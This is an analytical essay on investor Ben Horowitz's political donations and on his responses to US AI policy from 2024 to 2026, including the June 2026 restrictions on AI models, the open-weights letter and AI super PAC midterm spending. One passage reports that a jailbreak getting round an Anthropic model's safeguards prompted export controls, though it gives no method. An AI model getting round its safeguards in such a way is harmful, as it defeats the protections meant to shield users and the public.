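Horowitz made both of his large presidential gifts through super PACs, which can raise unlimited sums but may not give money to candidates. Bloomberg's *Silicon Valley’s Andreessen, Horowitz Give Millions to Trump* (2024) found in federal filings that he and Andreessen had each given $2.5 million to Right for America, which supported Trump. Andreessen alone gave another $844,600 to Trump's campaign and the Republican Party. By mid-October, the filings did not yet show a gift from Horowitz for Harris.

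The most likely candidate for the promised donation is a $2.5 million gift to BlackPAC, which LittleSis lists under Horowitz's name without a date. BlackPAC spent $20.8 million supporting Harris, according to ProPublica's *Blackpac Independent Expenditures* (2024). If this was that donation, Horowitz gave $2.5 million to each side.

| Recipient | Horowitz's gift | Date | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
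| Right for America, for Trump | $2.5 million | Late July 2024 | Bloomberg |
| BlackPAC, mostly for Harris | $2.5 million | Not given | LittleSis |
| 2024 Thune Republican Senate Victory | $31,917 | Not given | LittleSis |
| Steve Scalise's campaign and political committee | $8,300 | 27 September 2024 | Follow the Crypto |

The last row comes from Follow the Crypto, a website that tracks donations. Horowitz gave to Scalise, then the second-ranking Republican in the House, one week before writing the Harris letter. The table leaves out the firm's gifts to the crypto committee Fairshake, which were far larger.

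Friendship may explain why Horowitz gave to Harris in October, but it had not stopped him from funding her opponent in July. Bloomberg reported that the founders donated to Trump within days of Harris replacing Biden, so Horowitz probably knew the money would be used against a friend of ten years.

### His motives

Some evidence suggests that Horowitz acted out of conviction about policy. He had objected to Biden's order for months before he endorsed anyone, and Trump had promised to repeal it. He also expected the endorsement to upset people close to him, apologising to his mother on air and saying that many of his friends would probably be angry. And when Harris offered no technology policy, he did not change the firm's position, as the agenda required. But he asked little of Trump, which counts against conviction. He accepted a line in a platform and a remark over dinner, while treating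 Biden's far more detailed policy with suspicion.

Horowitz's financial interests also favored Trump. Schwartz (2024) put a16z's crypto arm at $7.6 billion when it announced another $25 million for Fairshake that May. The tax would have fallen on Horowitz as well as on the founders his firm backed. He openly told listeners that "the future of our business" was at stake. His financial interest in AI policy was more mixed. Axios noted that a16z had invested in OpenAI and that Andreessen sat on Facebook's board, so rules that protected big AI companies would have helped some of what Horowitz and Andreessen owned.

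Masnick thinks the real motive was access. He points to how long the founders spent discussing their failure to see Biden and Gensler, and to how much they evidently enjoyed Trump's company. Horowitz said that Trump's daughter Ivanka and her children had just been at his house and that they had all gone to see the magician David Copperfield. This is good evidence that access mattered to him, but it doesn't show that policy never did, as Masnick claims. People seek access to politicians mainly to change policy. The founders had also already met Biden's chief of staff and two other senior officials, and by their account what they heard there alarmed them more than being turned away.

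Hedging explains Horowitz's October gift to Harris better than his July endorsement of Trump. A person familiar with the couple's thinking told Business Insider that they wanted a working relationship with both candidates in the last days of a very close race. Matching gifts of $2.5 million would fit that aim, as do Horowitz's donations after Trump won. Follow the Crypto lists $3 million from him to MAGA Inc., Trump's super PAC, in February and March 2025. On 20 February he also gave $14,767 each to the Republican and Democratic committees for Senate races.

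## What did he say and do once the Trump administration began restricting AI models?

Horowitz got most of what he wanted on AI during Trump's first year back in office. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. In May his Commerce Department dropped a Biden rule, issued that January, which would have required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. In July the White House published an AI Action Plan in which it promised to support open-weight models and left developers to decide whether to publish their weights. It also told officials to test frontier models for national security risks.

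Trump had less success against state AI laws. Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on enforcing them, but the Senate rejected it 99 to 1. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge the laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so this helped AI companies much less than the ban would have.

Two people from a16z had also joined the administration. Sriram Krishnan became a White House adviser on AI, and Scott Kupor, the firm's managing partner, went to run the federal personnel office. Horowitz and Andreessen recorded a long conversation with David Sacks, then the White House's AI and crypto chief. In its notes to *David Sacks* (2025), posted that November, a16z promises to expose the "regulatory capture playbook" of certain AI companies and calls open source "America's secret weapon". Sacks was joining Horowitz in an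 accusation that Horowitz had made against the Biden White House in early 2024.

### The restrictions of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order asking developers to voluntarily give the government 30 days to review their models before release. One clause ruled out mandatory licensing. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models* (2026), called the order effectively Biden's plan, only less carefully thought out. The comparison is loose, because Trump asked for more than Biden had but let companies refuse. Biden required companies to report their test results but did not ask to examine models before release.

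Ten days later the government went much further and put export controls on two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mythos 5 was available only to organisations that Anthropic had vetted. Fable 5 was a version for everyone else, with extra safeguards that passed suspicious requests to a weaker model. According to Techdirt, the controls barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not tell which of its customers were foreign, so late on Friday 12 June it cut everyone off. The government had acted because Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, told it about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards.

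The government removed the controls about three weeks later. In the meantime it had also made OpenAI limit the release of its GPT-5.6 model, as Masnick wrote on 29 June. He cited reports that officials were furious with Meta, the only leading American developer that would not let them check its models in advance. If those reports are right, the review was voluntary mainly on paper. By August the White House had a plan to vet frontier models before their wide release, according to Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*

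| | Biden's order, October 2023 | Trump's order, 2 June 2026 | Export controls, 12 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training above 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological models | The planned release of an advanced model | A reported jailbreak |
| Legal force | Compulsory reports | Voluntary review | Compulsory |
| Power to stop a release | None | None on paper | Anthropic had to withdraw both models |
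| Open-weight models | A study of risks and benefits | Developers could publish without a review | Covered two closed models only |

The export controls were far harsher than anything in Biden's 2023 order. Biden's closest measure was the export rule that Trump dropped in May 2025. That rule covered sending a model's weights abroad, but it would not have stopped foreign customers from using an American model over the internet.

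The controls met some of Horowitz's own standards but not others. He wanted the law to govern what people do with AI, but these rules shut off a model to lawful and unlawful users alike. They also discriminated by nationality, although he had told Garfinkle eight months earlier that many Chinese nationals in America were helping his firm's companies. But he had also said in 2024 that government should regulate "when things start happening", and the jailbreak of a powerful model met that condition. Biden's order applied before anything had gone wrong, so on timing alone Horowitz had more reason to accept Trump's controls than the reports Biden required.

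### "Crickets from Marc and Ben"

In an article on 29 June, Masnick accused both founders of hypocrisy. He wrote that they had backed Trump because Trump would leave big models alone, but "it's crickets from Marc and Ben" now that Trump was restricting those models.

Horowitz seems to have stayed publicly silent in June, with no known comment on the 2 June order, the export controls or the limits on GPT-5.6. He appears on many podcasts, so his critics may have missed a passing remark. He may also have objected in private, which his contacts would have made easy. Publicly attacking an administration that had just forced a company to withdraw its best products could have hurt the companies he invests in. His silence therefore isn't evidence that he approved.

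Horowitz apparently said nothing when the Trump administration began restricting AI models in June, a striking change from how he treated Biden. In 2023 he signed a letter of protest within days of a Biden order that only required reports. The June restrictions were much closer to what he had said he feared. He had still been telling his story about the Biden official and the maths in February 2026, on Peter Diamandis's podcast *Moonshots*, according to a16z. On 8 May he talked about how technology companies should work with government in a16z's *Ben Horowitz on the Next Technology Era*.

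On 16 July, a couple of weeks after the controls ended, a16z republished the conversation with Sacks as *Replay 2025* (Horowitz, Andreessen and colleagues, 2026). The notes list "permissionless innovation" among its subjects. The timing was odd, since Sacks had been the official in charge of AI policy and Anthropic had just needed the government's permission to sell its models. I wouldn't read much into it, though, because the replay was the firm's decision and part of a summer series of old episodes.

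Masnick also concluded, more broadly, that the founders' real concerns had nothing to do with AI policy. Horowitz's actions in July count against that.

### Moonshot and the open letter

*7/22*, the 22 July issue of the daily technology newsletter mtslive, reported that Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, had accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of building its open-weight model Kimi K3 by distilling Fable 5, against Anthropic's terms of service. According to the newsletter, Moonshot also had access to advanced Nvidia chips in violation of export controls. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was threatening sanctions and a place on the Entity List, the government's export blacklist. Those measures could have stopped Americans from freely using Chinese open models.

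Nearly 200 startups, including the startup investor Y Combinator and the privacy company Proton, immediately asked Trump not to ban the models (Constantin, 2026, *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*). They warned that a ban would kill hundreds of companies and hand the market to Anthropic.

a16z signed a different letter, published on 24 July as Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It carries the names of 25 organisations and no individuals, so it is the firm's act and not Horowitz's. The signers included Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Nvidia, a reminder that open models have plenty of support in Big Tech as well as among startups.

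The letter is better argued than the one a16z sent Biden in 2023, which made a false claim about the "black box". This time the signers admitted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of them and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argued that attackers will have advanced AI anyway, so defenders need similarly capable models. They also said that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure". Their argument that protections should respond to "real and demonstrated harms" is close to what Horowitz had said about waiting for problems to appear. They asked the government to give startups and researchers more computing power, pay for shared data sets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

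The argument about defenders has limited force, since a company can give defenders access to a closed model without publishing it, as Anthropic had done with Mythos Preview in April. The June shutdown is a much better argument for the signers, but they left it out. When the government cut off Fable and Mythos, the National Security Agency lost a tool it had found useful, according to the reports Masnick cites. Anyone running a downloaded model on their own computers would have kept it. The signers may have thought mentioning this would annoy the administration they were trying to persuade.

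The letter distinguishes distillation as an ordinary technique from "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models", which it says deserve "targeted legal and commercial frameworks". It doesn't mention Moonshot or China, so it doesn't indicate whether the signers considered Kimi K3 a product of ordinary distillation or of unlawful extraction. Breaking a company's terms of service is not necessarily a crime, and the hard question for the government was what to do about American users who hadn't broken any terms.

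If Kratsios was right, the case both supports and weakens Horowitz's argument. Moonshot would have copied some of Fable's ability within weeks of its release in June, which fits his 2024 remarks on distillation and his view that America can't keep its AI secret for long. But Kimi K3 would be weaker evidence that openness produces innovation, because some of its ability would have come from a closed model that Anthropic had paid to develop. And if rivals can do this routinely, investors will have less reason to fund models like Fable.

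Horowitz was a guest on mtslive's programme that same week, on 22 July, along with Travis Kalanick, the co-founder of Uber, whose new robotics company had just raised $1.7 billion in a round that a16z led. On 26 July a16z posted an interview in which Horowitz argued that open models are critical for security, innovation and competition. He discussed the "growing push to restrict open models", distillation, China's role in open-source AI, and what would happen if a handful of frontier laboratories dominated the industry. The firm's summary does not record whether he believed the charge against Moonshot or what he thought the government should do about it.

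Horowitz did speak up, within a month of Masnick's article, when the administration threatened models that his firm's startups use. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that he never cared about policy. But he spoke about the threat to open models, and in a16z's summary that threat comes from the frontier laboratories. Trump, Bessent and Kratsios do not appear in the summary, although Bessent was threatening the sanctions and Horowitz had readily blamed the White House by name in 2024.

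### The calls to slow down

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow the development of frontier AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Horowitz is not known to have replied directly. His closest public statement came on 17 October, on the *All-In* podcast, where he appeared with Sacks and the investors Jason Calacanis and Chamath Palihapitiya. *AI泡沫破了吗？* ("Has the AI bubble burst?"), a Chinese account of the episode by 鲍, includes a translation of his remarks.

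According to that account, Horowitz dismissed the fear that AI models will improve themselves until nobody can control them. He said this would require four conditions, none of which had yet been met. He compared people with this fear to people who create a virus in a laboratory to prevent a pandemic that does not exist.

The comparison to growing a dangerous virus works better against Anthropic than against a slowdown. Anthropic says that powerful AI could be dangerous and builds it anyway, partly in the hope of making it safe, and many people who worry about AI criticise the company for that. But the obvious response to someone growing a dangerous virus would be to make them stop or at least slow down, which is roughly what Amodei was asking for. Horowitz's argument against a slowdown therefore depends entirely on his claim about the preconditions. That claim is about the present, while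 the purpose of a slowdown is to prepare before the preconditions arrive.

In the same episode he said that investors would rush to buy shares in OpenAI and Anthropic because the two companies threaten almost any stock portfolio. This is consistent with thinking that people will keep control of AI, since a technology can ruin companies without escaping human control. But it is in tension with his 2024 comparison of AI to the first cars. If two companies can already threaten almost every business on the stock market, the government has a good reason to want to know what their next models can do.

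Sacks, who had left his White House post by then, used the episode to accuse Anthropic of running a "psyop" against open source. Anthropic had warned that small models could power a worm that attacks smart-home devices. Sacks replied that small models are the safest kind. This was Sacks's argument, not Horowitz's, but both men focused on answering Anthropic's warnings, much as a16z had in July.

### The money for the 2026 midterms

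a16z meanwhile paid for a campaign against AI regulation. In August 2025 it helped to launch Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, with Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and other donors. They announced more than $100 million in initial commitments. The network copied the crypto committee Fairshake by setting up one affiliate to support Republicans and another to support Democrats. The design fits the firm's promise to judge politicians without regard to party.

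Leading the Future's best-known target was Alex Bores, a Democratic New York legislator who had written a state bill to regulate AI and was running for Congress in Manhattan. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis of election records for The Intercept, reports that Leading the Future and its main opponent, the pro-regulation network Public First, together spent $50.7 million in the primaries. They spent $21.3 million of that, or 42%, supporting or opposing Bores (figures summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC*, 2026). He lost in June, the same month the Trump administration forced Anthropic to withdraw its models. Afterwards he said that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

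On the other side, Anthropic doubled its political spending to $40 million in July, according to mtslive, to support Public First's nonprofit arm, which wants safety tests, transparency rules and export controls. Horowitz's complaint that AI laboratories lobby for regulation is therefore accurate about Anthropic, though his own firm was lobbying against regulation at least as hard.

Leading the Future was more cautious in the general election. By 26 October it had spent $7.4 million on it and reported $34 million in cash across its network. Only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The Intercept found that Leading the Future had sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog group says this broke disclosure rules. The network did not respond to a request for comment.

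*AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed lost, and so did their biggest general-election bet, in South Carolina. Public First called it "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". That overstates it, because Democrats won heavily across the country and Republican candidates would have struggled with or without the industry's money.

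Crypto committees spent much more than AI ones. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms*, reports that Fairshake and its allies spent over $170 million of the about $260 million they had raised. They spent $40 million in Ohio, where their candidate lost to the Democrat Sherrod Brown, whom Fairshake had spent a similar sum to defeat in 2024.

Molly White, who tracks the crypto and AI industries' political money, put their combined spending at $250 million, which leaves roughly $80 million for AI. By the morning after the election, news organisations had called twelve of the competitive races in which the committees had spent money. White (2026) reported in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* that the committees' side had lost nine of them, with $74.7 million spent on losers and $28.3 million on winners. Most of that was probably crypto money,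 since the AI committees had largely stayed out of close races. In a longer analysis nine days later, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) pointed out that the committees had gone undefeated only in races their candidates were always going to win.

These totals combine money from many donors, so they can't be used to determine how much came from a16z, let alone from Horowitz himself. His largest known personal gift since the 2024 election is still the $3 million he gave to Trump's super PAC in early 2025, more than a year before the restrictions.
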